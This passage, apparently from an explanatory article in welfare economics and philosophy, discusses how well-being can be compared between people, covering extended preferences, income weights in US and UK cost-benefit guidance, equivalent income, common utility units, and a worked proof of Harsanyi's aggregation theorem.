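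The second horn of the dilemma assumes a stricter idea of rationality. A fully informed person knows which lives are better, even when people's preferences are what make them better, and a rational person does not prefer what she knows to be worse. Olga must then accept Neil's ranking of his own possible lives, which removes the circularity. But if she and Neil still disagree about whether her academic life is better than his banking life, the two lives are incomparable, because if either were at least as good as the other, both people would have to rank it at least as high. If even one rational person thinks education makes a life worse, a life with more education is no better than an otherwise identical life with less. Even in a moderately sized country, someone will disagree about almost any pair of lives, so almost no comparisons will be left.

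On the third horn, rational preferences match the facts about well-being exactly, so no rational person prefers either of two incomparable lives to the other. Everyone then has the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi claimed. But we could no longer work out what Robert's ideal preferences would be by studying him alone, because they would have to agree with Sarah's. If Sarah had never existed, his ideal preferences might have been different, even if he didn't care about her. Idealising people this far would probably also change their fundamental values, although many people find the theory attractive because it judges lives by those values. The theory also becomes circular. Preferences are rational because they match the facts about well-being, and rational preferences determine those facts. Greaves and Lederman compare this with saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it,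 where being rational includes having true beliefs about mathematics. They admit the position is consistent but doubt that it would appeal to anyone drawn to preference-satisfaction theories.

### Combining extended preferences that differ

A defender who accepts that people disagree also needs a rule for combining their extended rankings into one. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, prove that this raises a problem like Arrow's. They consider rules that meet four conditions. The first two are Arrow's weak Pareto and independence conditions, applied to lives instead of outcomes. The third is that the combined ranking must be transitive, so if one life is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. The fourth is that the rule must not favour anyone arbitrarily, though it may give Ann's preferences extra weight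 on lives lived as Ann if it does the same for Bob on lives lived as Bob.

If people's rational preferences can vary enough, any such rule gives each person a veto, so if anyone prefers one life to another, the rule cannot rank the second life above the first. Greaves and Lederman call this the Spinelessness Theorem. Unlike Arrow, they do not require the rule to rank every pair of lives or to work for every ranking people could conceivably have. Using people's preferences among gambles does not avoid the result, for the same reason that separate cardinal scales did not help in Arrow's original setting.

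Greaves and Lederman advise defenders to give up independence. Some voting theorists support it because they think rules without it encourage people to misreport their preferences, but that concern doesn't apply here because nobody is voting. One alternative is the Kemeny-Young rule, which chooses the overall ranking that disagrees with people's own rankings on the fewest pairs, counted over everyone. This rule ignores what people's gambles reveal about the sizes of differences, so they propose looking for a version that uses utilities, though they don't offer a finished one.

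### Sympathy in place of empathy

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps extended preferences but changes how people form them. Harsanyi's spectator imagines herself in the place of each person whose life she ranks. Adler objects that she cannot fully do this if the other person has attributes that she could not acquire without becoming someone else. He therefore replaces this empathy with sympathy, which is care and concern for the person who lives the life. For example, a parent can judge that missing a year of school would be worse for one child than for another without imagining being either of them.

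Adler also expects sympathetic spectators to differ, so he does not need Harsanyi's claim that everyone shares one ranking. This makes his account more realistic, but Greaves and Lederman think it abandons the original project. When a spectator ranks Ann's life against Bob's, Adler treats her ranking as a judgement about who is better off. If that judgement is correct, something must make it so, and her preferences cannot if her ranking is only a judgement. They also note that Adler has favoured a rule under which one life is at least as good as another only if every spectator ranks it at least as high. This again gives each spectator a veto, with the same loss of comparisons as on the second horn. Sympathy may well explain how people judge one another's well-being, but a preference-satisfaction theory also needs an account of what those judgements are about.

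### Giving every scale the same length

Greaves and Lederman suggest two other ways to save the preference-satisfaction theory. The first treats strength of desire as a basic psychological fact that can be compared between people, as we seem to do when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. Few philosophers have developed this idea. The second, which they call structuralism, derives comparisons from the structure of each person's ordinary preferences.

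A simple structuralist rule treats Ann and Bob as equally well off if each has an outcome at the same place in their own ranking. But this ignores information from their preferences among gambles. If those preferences give Ann utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for three outcomes, her utility gaps are 4 and 6, yet counting places treats them as equal. Relative utilitarianism, a better-known rule that we met under Arrow's theorem, keeps this information. It rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds the scores across people. In 1999 the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed that only this rule satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions applied to preferences among gambles.

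The main difficulty is that these comparisons depend on the menu of options, as we saw when Bob lost his best outcome. Ann's and Bob's utilities are still (10, 2) under X and (6, 5) under Y. The table shows what happens when we instead add a third option, Z.

| Options available | Ann's scores for X and Y | Bob's scores for X and Y | Totals for X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y only | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
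| X, Y and Z = (0, 5) | 1 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1.6 |
| X, Y and Z = (6, 20) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0.17 | 1 and 0.17 |

With only X and Y available, the rule always gives a tie, however much is at stake for either person. Adding a third option, Z, can break the tie in either direction. If Z would be terrible for Ann, her loss from Y looks small by comparison, and the rule ranks Y above X. If Z would be wonderful for Bob, his gain from Y looks small, and the rule ranks X above Y. Equalising the variance of people's utilities produces the same reversal.

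Ignoring options that nobody has reason to choose removes part of the problem. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) measure each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the options and gambles for which no alternative would benefit one person without harming another. They derive this scale from six conditions and use it to measure how far an option falls short of the best total. The first Z drops out because it is as good as Y for Bob and worse for Ann, so X and Y tie again. But the second Z is on the frontier, so it still puts X ahead of Y.

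One could also avoid the dependence on the menu by measuring each person's range over every conceivable outcome. Greaves and Lederman object that it is unclear what counts as conceivable. Their more basic worry is that more may be at stake for one person than for another. If Kate cares far more than John about which ice cream she gets, a range measured over flavours alone gives their wishes equal weight. A range that covers all possible lives can take this difference into account. But if Kate cared more than John about the whole span from the worst possible life to the best, even this scale would ignore the difference. Greaves and Lederman grant that it is less obvious that such people exist.

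The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that equalising ranges is nonetheless the best a preference theory can do. A person who has the outcome she ranks highest cannot have her preferences satisfied any further, so the theory has no ground for placing one person's top above another's, and the same goes for the bottom. Hausman thought the resulting comparisons were morally unattractive, which counts against the idea that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. Suppose the best life Ann can imagine is a quiet one in her village, while Bob dreams of ruling an empire. If both live quietly in the village, Ann is at the top of her scale and Bob is well below the top of his. An egalitarian who used these scales would have to give priority to Bob, although the two may differ only in how ambitious their preferences are.

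### Allowing a range of exchange rates

Each normalisation implies an exchange rate between Ann and Bob. Let r be the number of Ann's units that one of Bob's units is worth. In a move from X to Y, Ann loses 4 units and Bob gains 3, worth 3r of hers, so X is better if r is less than 4/3 and Y is better if r is greater. With only X and Y available, equalising ranges sets r at exactly 4/3. Adding (0, 5) sets it at 10/3, and adding (6, 20) instead sets it at 2/9.

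In 1970 Sen proposed admitting every rate that seems reasonable and keeping only the rankings that hold under all of them, an approach known as partial comparability. If r lies between 0.5 and 1.2, X is better than Y. If it lies between 1.5 and 3, Y is better. If we know only that r lies between 1 and 2, we cannot rank the two. Admitting every positive rate leaves only the rankings that follow from the Pareto principle, and admitting a single rate gives a weighted sum.

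Even a wide range of possible exchange rates can be enough to rank many policies. Suppose a new policy gives Ann 9 and Bob 8. The Pareto principle does not rank it against X, because Ann loses 1 and Bob gains 6. But the new policy is better at any exchange rate above 1/6, which includes all three rates that came from equalising ranges. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's question of whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Answering it does not require a precise exchange rate. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2009), Pivato argues that rough comparisons are also enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

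Two policies that we cannot rank need not be equally good. Let r lie between 1 and 2, and suppose we improve X slightly so that Ann gets 10.5. The improved policy is better than X. If X and Y were equally good, the improved policy would also be better than Y. But it is better than Y only when r is below 1.5, so we cannot rank those two either. A government that must choose between X and Y therefore needs some other reason for its choice.

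The method also needs a way to decide which rates are reasonable. Pivato looks for evidence in how people compare their own past and future selves. Someone who says she became happier after leaving a job is comparing two versions of herself, and someone deciding whether to have psychotherapy is comparing future selves who may want different things. He thinks that if people can make these comparisons, they can plausibly make at least some comparisons with others too. In one of his models, each person can accurately compare only people who are psychologically similar to them. Where these local judgements overlap and are consistent, we can link them to compare people who are very different. The argument is weakest when it moves from one life to another, because people have at least imperfect memories of their own past selves but no memories of being someone else.

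Pivato distinguishes two explanations of why some comparisons remain unresolved. Every life may have an exact place in a complete ranking, but we don't know what it is. In that case, better evidence about Ann and Bob could narrow the range of rates until we could rank X against Y. Or there may be no fact about who is better off unless the difference is clear, so some of the range would remain however much we learned about them.

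## Can money or another common unit serve as the scale?

Governments usually set an exchange rate between Ann's well-being and Bob's, and their economists usually do this through cost-benefit analysis. They estimate how much each person who gains from a change would pay to have it, and how much each person who loses would pay to prevent it. If the gainers would pay more in total than the losers, the change counts as an improvement.

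Suppose a new road would save Ann time but bring noise to Bob's street. Ann would pay up to $100 for the time saved, and Bob would pay up to $80 to prevent the noise. Measured by willingness to pay, the road's benefit exceeds its harm by $20. But Ann earns $60,000 a year and Bob earns $15,000. Bob's $80 is about three times as large a share of his income as Ann's $100 is of hers, and he would have to give up more important things to pay it. He may offer less than Ann only because he has less money, even if the noise would harm him more than the road would help her.

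### Weighting dollars by income

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. According to OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), every total of net benefits uses weights, and the traditional sum uses weights that make a dollar equally valuable to everyone. OMB therefore considers it inaccurate to call that sum "unweighted". The alternative is to give each person's dollars a weight that depends on income:

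weight = (median income / person's income)^e

The exponent e is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If e is 0, a dollar is worth the same at every income. If e is 1, an extra 1 per cent of income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar loses half its value when income doubles. If e is 1.4, the figure OMB chose, a dollar loses about 62 per cent of its value when income doubles.

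Ann's weight is (30,000/60,000)^1.4, or 0.38, so her gain of $100 counts as about 38. Bob's is (30,000/15,000)^1.4, or 2.64, so his loss of $80 counts as about 211, and the road now fails by a wide margin.

| Elasticity e | Ann's gain | Bob's loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (traditional sum) | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| 1 | 50 | 160 | −110 |
| 1.3 (current UK figure) | 41 | 197 | −156 |
| 1.4 (US figure of 2023) | 38 | 211 | −173 |

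Any elasticity above about 0.16 reverses the verdict, so it makes little difference here whether 1.3 or 1.4 is closer to the truth.

Robbins's objection to comparing a rich man's pounds with a poor man's applies to this formula too, because it assumes that people with the same income get the same benefit from an extra dollar. That may be a sensible assumption about averages when a policy affects millions of people and nobody knows how their capacities for well-being differ. The traditional sum, read as a measure of well-being, makes the less believable assumption that a dollar does as much for Ann as for Bob. The formula's weights correct only for how much a dollar benefits each person. A prioritarian would give Bob additional weight, because a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is.

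### What governments now do

OMB issued the revised circular on 9 November 2023. It allowed but did not require agencies to use income weights, and any agency that used them also had to show the traditional estimate. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directing OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the version of 17 September 2003. The White House also lists a memorandum of 8 April 2025 on the rescission and reinstatement of Circular A-94, the companion guidance on federal programmes.

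The United Kingdom still uses weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which government departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, contains the same formula with an exponent of 1.3, taken from a review of international evidence. Analysts first adjust household incomes for size and composition, because a single person can live better than a family of four on the same income. They may then apply the weights, but must present weighted and unweighted estimates side by side. Ministers do not have to choose the option with the best ratio of benefits to costs, and they can consider distributional effects separately.

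US agencies routinely used one kind of income weighting long before 2023. They value a lower risk of death by what people would pay for it. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Richer people would pay more for the same reduction, but agencies apply a single figure to everyone. OMB explained that this already has the effect of an income weight, and told agencies not to weight these benefits again.

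Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, objects that the 2023 weights penalise households with higher incomes and could cause large inefficiencies when agencies apply them to property losses. Suppose a flood wall would prevent $100 of damage to Ann's house and cost a taxpayer on the median income $50. Weighting reduces Ann's benefit to $38, so the wall fails the test, even though Ann could repay the taxpayer in full and still gain. Viscusi also doubts that the single figure for risks of death exactly offsets the weights. If people's willingness to pay for safety rises more slowly with income than the weights fall, weighting what each group would pay would give richer people less protection.

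A weighted test can also approve a wasteful way of helping the poor. A project that costs Ann $100 and gives Bob only $40 passes, because his gain counts as 106 and her loss as 38. Giving Bob the $100 in cash would help him much more. Many economists therefore prefer to choose projects by the traditional sum and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. But taxes also cause waste, since people may work less or shelter their income to avoid them. The argument also fails if nobody actually gives Bob the cash, just as the Kaldor-Hicks test fails when the winners don't compensate the losers.

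To apply weights, analysts must also know who finally gains and loses. A manufacturer that must fit safer equipment may pass the cost on to its customers, workers or owners, and these groups have different incomes. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) examines such problems of modelling and data in the 2023 guidance. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a study for the UK Department for Transport, considers how the benefits of transport schemes pass into other markets. For example, a faster train to a poor district may let landlords raise the rent. The research organisation Equitable Growth (2025) nevertheless argues that weighting is feasible for many US federal agencies.

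### Equivalent income

Income weights treat two people with the same income alike even if one is seriously ill. One could compare people on income, health and leisure together, but people disagree about how much health is worth. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, start from two principles. The first is that two people with the same circumstances and the same preferences are equally well off. The second is that a person with given preferences is better off in the circumstances they prefer. They defend the second by appealing to autonomy, because a planner who ranked a man's possible lives against his preferences would be replacing his judgement about his life with her own.

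Neither principle compares people whose preferences differ. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and his co-authors fill this gap with equivalent income. This is the income that, with good health and other reference conditions, a person would find exactly as good as their actual situation. (It is different from the adjustment for household size in the Green Book.)

Suppose Dana and Eli both have severe asthma. Dana has $30,000 a year and would give up to $12,000 of it to be healthy, so her equivalent income is $18,000. Eli has $25,000 and would give up to $3,000, so his is $22,000. By this measure Eli is better off, although Dana has more money and the same illness, because asthma is a greater loss to her by her own standards than it is to him by his. If a treatment left Dana healthy with $20,000, her equivalent income would rise to $20,000, which matches her preference for being healthy on that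 income over being ill on $30,000.

If the reference condition is asthma instead of good health, Dana's equivalent income is the $30,000 she has and Eli's is the $25,000 he has, so Dana is better off. Both reference conditions respect each person's ranking of their own possible lives, so we cannot use those rankings to choose between them. The choice affects only how Dana compares with Eli, which is the question we wanted to answer.

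Defenders of good health as the reference argue that if two people are healthy, we can compare their incomes without asking how much either would pay to avoid illness. If both are ill, comparing incomes alone ignores that one of them minds the illness far more. This is a good argument, but it is a moral one about which differences between people should count. Critics can reply that Dana cannot be worse off than Eli when she has everything he has and $5,000 more. An obvious reference is also harder to find for other conditions, such as working hours or family size.

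Money-metric utility works the same way with reference prices. It is the amount of money a person would need, at those prices, to be as well off as they are now. Both measures produce dollar figures that we can use to compare people's levels of well-being. But if we simply add them up, we again assume that a dollar is worth the same to rich and poor.

### A unit that need not be money

In 1957 the mathematicians Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that we seem to have no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to find out how their units of utility relate. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (August 2026), Caradonna and Raines try to build one in five steps from people's preferences among outcomes.

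1. Start with a numeraire, a good in which we measure the value of other things. If Ann's utility is the number of dollars she has plus some function of everything else, t more dollars always raise it by t.
2. Replace dollars with any rule for changing outcomes by degrees. Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding two units and then three must have the same effect as adding five. "Double every quantity once per unit" is such a rule. Caradonna and Raines call the imaginary good that the rule adds a virtual commodity.
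3. A virtual commodity is a numeraire for Ann if she always prefers more of it, and if adding the same amount to two outcomes never changes which of them she prefers.
4. It is the unit of her utility function if adding t units to any outcome raises her utility by exactly t. Every smooth utility function has at least one such unit, and choosing the unit fixes the function except for an added constant.
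5. Ann's and Bob's utilities are comparable if one virtual commodity is the unit of both.

If φ_t(x) is outcome x with t units added, the last condition is that u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t for every person's utility function u.

Suppose Ann and Bob each care only about their own income. If the common unit is an extra dollar for each of them, their incomes can serve as comparable utilities. If the unit is instead a doubling of each person's income, the comparable utilities are the base-2 logarithms of their incomes, which rise by 1 each time income doubles.

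Caradonna and Raines then prove that a planner must rank outcomes by the sum of comparable utilities, given the same conditions d'Aspremont and Gevers used to derive this rule in 1977. D'Aspremont and Gevers assumed that unit comparisons were possible, whereas Caradonna and Raines define when they are. Nebel's doubts about anonymity and the invariance condition also apply here.

In the road example, the road passes if the unit is a dollar, as it does with an elasticity of 0, and fails if the unit is a doubling of income, as it does with an elasticity of 1. Both units meet the definition of comparability, so that definition does not settle whether to build the road.

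The definition does exclude some sets of utilities. If two people have the same preferences and one person's utility function is the square of the other's, no single unit fits both. There is also no common unit if, at some outcome, no possible change would benefit everyone. For example, when three people divide a fixed sum of money and care only about their own shares, no change can benefit all three. To find a common unit, a planner would have to consider outcomes in which the sum is larger or smaller.

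But when people care only about their own incomes, and those incomes can vary independently, the definition excludes very little. Each unit of a virtual commodity could give Ann a dollar and Bob a tenth of a cent. Utilities measured in this commodity would be comparable, and their sum would count each of Bob's dollars a thousand times as heavily as each of Ann's. A shared unit therefore need not be equally good for everyone. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel.

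One argument against adding up money-metric utilities uses an example about taxes. Two households have an income of 1 and a third has an income of 2. The poorer two spend 20 and 50 per cent of their incomes on the first of two goods, and the richest spends 80 per cent. Two tax reforms bring in the same revenue, one by raising the price of the first good and the other by raising the price of the second. Measured in a unit that increases all quantities in proportion, the households' losses add up to 0.65 under the first reform and 0.88 under the second, so the first is better. Measured in money-metric utilities, at reference prices that make the first good twice as expensive as the second, the losses add up to 1.55 and 1.31, so the second is better. The rankings differ because money-metric utilities give more weight to the richest household, which buys most of the first good.

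Caradonna and Raines call the money-metric sum incoherent because these three utilities have no common unit. However, their test applies each change as if every household held the same bundle of goods. If a unit could add different amounts to different households' bundles, as with the dollar and the tenth of a cent, these money-metric utilities would pass the test. The example is better evidence that the choice of unit can reverse a decision than that money cannot be the unit.

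### Units for gambles

The definition excludes much more when everyone has preferences over the same set of gambles. Suppose Ann and Bob will each receive the same prize of $0, $50 or $100, and a planner must choose the odds. Plan P makes $50 practically certain. Plan Q gives almost even chances of $0 and $100. We can set each person's VNM utility at 0 for $0 and 1 for $100. Ann dislikes risk, so her utility for $50 is 0.9. Bob likes risk, so his is 0.2. Plan P therefore gives Ann an expected utility of about 0.9 and Bob about 0.2, while plan Q gives each of them about 0.5.

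| What adding a unit does | What the planner maximises | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a fixed amount of probability from $0 to $100 | The sum of the two utilities | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Moves a fixed amount of probability from $0 to $50 | The sum after dividing Ann's utility by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Raises the chances of $50 and $100 by the same percentage, at the expense of $0 | The product of the two utilities | 0.18 | 0.25 |

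The first rule is relative utilitarianism, which gives everyone's scale the same length. The second is also a weighted sum of VNM utilities, the form that Harsanyi's theorems support. Its weights are set so that each person's utility rises by 1 when we add one unit. The third is the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over the worst prize. Its logarithm is also a sum of comparable utilities.

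Caradonna and Raines prove that if a group's preferences are varied enough, every common unit moves probability in one of these two ways or a combination of them. Every sum of comparable utilities then corresponds to a weighted sum of VNM utilities (such as relative utilitarianism), the Nash product, or a mixture of the two. A planner could not, for example, add up the square roots of everyone's VNM utilities, because the square roots would have no common unit.

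This partly answers critics such as John Weymark and John Roemer, who asked why anyone should add up VNM utilities when other functions represent the same preferences equally well. Most of those functions cannot share a unit. But Ann's well-being could still be the square root of her VNM utility, even without a common unit. The theorem restricts the scales a planner can use under this definition, but it does not prove Bernoulli's hypothesis about VNM utility and well-being.

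It also leaves the planner with several units to choose from. Caradonna and Raines stress that choosing one requires economic or moral considerations beyond people's preferences. In the table, Ann prefers plan P and Bob prefers plan Q, so a planner who picks a unit also decides whose preference prevails.

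## How does Harsanyi derive a sum of utilities from choice under risk?

In the example of plans P and Q, the planner's choice of unit decided whether she maximised a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's VNM utilities or their product. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) gave a reason to use a weighted sum. Many economists had by then stopped adding up utilities. Harsanyi noted that Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with a social welfare function of any form, which people would choose according to their own ethical or political values. Harsanyi argued that three modest premises about risk require this function to be a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities.

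A prospect gives each possible outcome a probability, such as a 60 per cent chance of X and a 40 per cent chance of Y. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes the following.

1. Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies expected utility theory, the set of conditions that let us construct a VNM scale for Ann.
2. The social ranking of prospects satisfies expected utility theory too.
3. Ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

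It follows that there are positive weights a and b such that one prospect is better than another exactly when it has the higher value of

a × (Ann's expected utility) + b × (Bob's expected utility)

and likewise for any larger number of people. None of the premises mentions adding one person's utility to another's. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi was the first to argue convincingly for the summing, which Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare took for granted in their own arguments for utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk read the third premise as a form of individualism. It makes the overall ranking depend only on what is good for individuals, and so excludes what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state".

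### A proof for two people

Proofs of the theorem usually rely on algebra that gives little sense of why the result is true. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead repeatedly replace one prospect with an equally good one. In their example, Ann and Bob each get a piece of fruit and care only about their own. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. We want to know how good it is overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

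1. Construct a scale for each person, with a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0. Suppose an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. Her utility for an apple is then 0.6. Suppose a strawberry is exactly as good for Bob as a 50 per cent chance of a banana, so his utility for it is 0.5.
2. Construct a social scale in the same way, with two bananas at 1 and two coconuts at 0. By ex ante Pareto, every other allocation lies between these two. Its social value is the chance of two bananas, and otherwise two coconuts, that would be exactly as good.
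3. Find the social value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Suppose it is 0.5. Suppose the social value of giving Bob the banana and Ann the coconut is also 0.5. These two numbers will be the weights.
4. Give Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. For Ann, the apple is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way. By ex ante Pareto, this allocation is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana for Ann alone and otherwise two coconuts. A banana for Ann alone is worth 0.5, so the allocation is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob are worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
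5. Compare two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Apart | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall.

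6. Let x be the social value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob. The first gamble is worth half of x, since two coconuts are worth 0. The second is worth half of 0.30 plus half of 0.25. These are equal, so x = 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.

The answer is the weighted sum of the two utilities, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5. With other numbers, the same steps give Ann's weight times her utility plus Bob's weight times his.

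Ann was indifferent between policy Y from the first section and a 60 per cent chance of her best outcome, and Bob between Y and a 50 per cent chance of his, so Y gives them utilities of 0.6 and 0.5. With these weights, Y also has a social value of 0.55. On the same scales, X gives Ann 1 and Bob 0.2, so its social value is 0.6, which is higher than Y's.

### What each premise contributes

Harsanyi gets the sum by applying expected utility theory to the social ranking, because the theory makes the value of a gamble a probability-weighted sum of the values of its outcomes. Ex ante Pareto turns this sum over outcomes into a sum over people in step 5, where it makes no difference whether Ann's apple and Bob's strawberry come on the same side of the coin or on opposite sides. Applying expected utility theory to individuals gives us the utilities 0.6 and 0.5, and lets us use them when Ann or Bob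 faces a gamble.

A planner who cares only about the worse-off person shows why both social premises are needed. Suppose she scores each outcome by the lower of the two utilities and then averages over heads and tails. The first gamble scores 0.25 and the second scores 0. She prefers the first, although Ann and Bob are both indifferent, so she violates ex ante Pareto.

If she instead calculates each person's expected utility first and then takes the lower, the two gambles tie at 0.25. But she then scores a banana for Ann alone at 0, a banana for Bob alone at 0, and a coin toss between them at 0.5. Expected utility theory doesn't allow a gamble to be better than each of its possible outcomes. The Nash product violates the theory in the same way, with scores of 0, 0 and 0.25, so Harsanyi's premises exclude that product too. Egalitarians reply that such a planner may be right and one of the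 premises wrong.

Harsanyi's 1955 version used a weaker Pareto condition, which says only that two prospects are equally good overall if everyone is indifferent between them. A planner who subtracts Bob's utility from Ann's satisfies this condition. Later versions rule out negative and zero weights by adding that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The weights may also not be unique. If Ann and Bob rank all prospects alike, for instance, only the total of their weights matters. According to *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008), the weights are unique if, for each person, there are two prospects that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not.

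The proof also requires mixed allocations, such as an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Harsanyi assumed, without saying so, that people's outcomes can be freely recombined in this way. Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, but Harsanyi did not state the assumption until 1992. In practice, outcomes often cannot be recombined; Ann and Bob, for example, must breathe the same air. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that ethical theory can consider cases that are merely possible. Other proofs avoid the assumption, but they use less intuitive mathematics and do not guarantee unique weights.

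### When people and planners fall short of the premises

A real planner may not always follow unanimous preferences. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows small violations. The planner and all the individuals have VNM utilities, and whenever x is at least as good as y for everyone, the planner's utility for x can be below her utility for y by at most a fixed amount ε. Nascimento proves that this condition holds if and only if the planner's utility is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights.

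For example, suppose Ann's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0 and 0, Bob's are 0, 1 and 1, and the planner's are 0, 0.9 and 1. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the last two outcomes, but the planner prefers the third by 0.1. If we give Bob a weight of 0.95 and Ann a weight of 0, the weighted sums are 0, 0.95 and 0.95, all within 0.05 of the planner's utilities. Nascimento needs a stronger condition to guarantee a positive weight for everyone.

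The result is useful only if ε is small compared with the planner's whole scale. For the planner who averages the lower utility over heads and tails, ε is large. She gives 0.5 to a coin toss between two bananas and two coconuts, and 0 to a coin toss over which of Ann and Bob gets the only banana, although each has an even chance of a banana in both tosses. With a gap of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the result guarantees only that some weighted sum comes within 0.25 of her utilities.

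Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. If they don't, ex ante Pareto can conflict with any weighted sum that gives everyone a positive weight. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent, and Bob thinks it is 20 per cent. They can make a bet in which Ann gains utility if it rains and loses the same amount if it doesn't, with the reverse for Bob. Both expect to gain, so the bet is better according to ex ante Pareto. But whatever positive weights the planner uses, we can set the two stakes so that Ann's and Bob's weighted gains and losses cancel whether or not it rains. The planner's sum then ranks the bet as equal to no bet, whatever she believes about the rain.

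*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) models each person as considering one or more probability distributions, some of which may seem more plausible to them than others. If preferences are diverse enough, the planner's utility function must still be a weighted sum of individual utility functions. But she can give everyone a positive weight only if at least one distribution is among the most plausible for every person. Ann and Bob share no such distribution in the rain example.

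### What the weights mean

Harsanyi's premises don't require our assumption in step 3 that a banana for Ann alone is as good as a banana for Bob alone. If a planner values the first at 0.4 and the second at 0.6, then X scores 0.52 and Y scores 0.54, so she chooses Y, whereas the planner with equal weights chooses X.

Equal weights of 0.5 do not show that a planner treats Ann and Bob equally unless we have established that a unit on Ann's scale is comparable with a unit on Bob's. The weights depend on the units we choose. If we set Bob's utility for a banana at 2 instead of 1, his utility for a strawberry rises to 1, and his weight must fall to 0.25 to keep the planner's ranking the same. We could also choose units that make both weights 1, so any weighted sum can be written as an unweighted one.

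Sen also objected in 1986 that Harsanyi's theorem starts from one fixed set of preferences, so it doesn't require the weights to stay the same when preferences change, as utilitarianism does. A planner could satisfy the theorem and still give Ann a weight of 0.5 while she likes apples and 0.2 if she comes to like pears. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers by restating the theorem for a social welfare functional, a device of Sen's that covers every possible list of VNM utilities. He assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, Pareto indifference, prospects over at least three outcomes, and social rankings that all satisfy expected utility theory. He proves that the same weights must then apply to every list.

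D'Aspremont and Mongin obtain a similar result while keeping people's preferences fixed and changing only the numbers that represent them. They also connect Harsanyi's theorem with the invariance conditions in Sen's framework. Under expected utility theory, mixing two prospects in the same proportion with a third must not change their ranking. If the third prospect has a 40 per cent chance, mixing multiplies everyone's utilities by 0.6 and adds a constant that can differ from person to person. When we can compare units of utility across people but not levels, changes of this kind must not affect the ranking either. D'Aspremont and Mongin prove that the two requirements are equivalent under welfarism. Adding anonymity and the Pareto principle then gives everyone the same weight.

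However, if the weights stay fixed, doubling Bob's numbers alone can change the ranking, even though his preferences haven't changed. Under the functional, the doubling therefore counts as a change in Bob's well-being rather than a change of unit, which assumes that his units were comparable with Ann's from the start. Without this assumption, Arrow's dictatorship result applies again. D'Aspremont and Mongin conclude that the aggregation theorem is ethically no better and no worse than earlier derivations of the utilitarian rule.

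### Does the theorem compare people?

Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's original theorem, for a single set of preferences, involves comparisons of well-being. Broome argued in 1987 that it assumes such comparisons are possible. Step 3 is naturally read this way, since the planner seems to weigh what a banana does for Ann against what it does for Bob.

Richard Jeffrey argued in 1971 that we can derive comparisons of well-being between people from the theorem. If we know how Ann and Bob each rank the prospects, and we judge a certain social ranking to be fair, we can work out the weights and infer the comparisons from them. For instance, if weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are fair, replacing Ann's coconut with an apple is a bigger gain than replacing Bob's with a strawberry.

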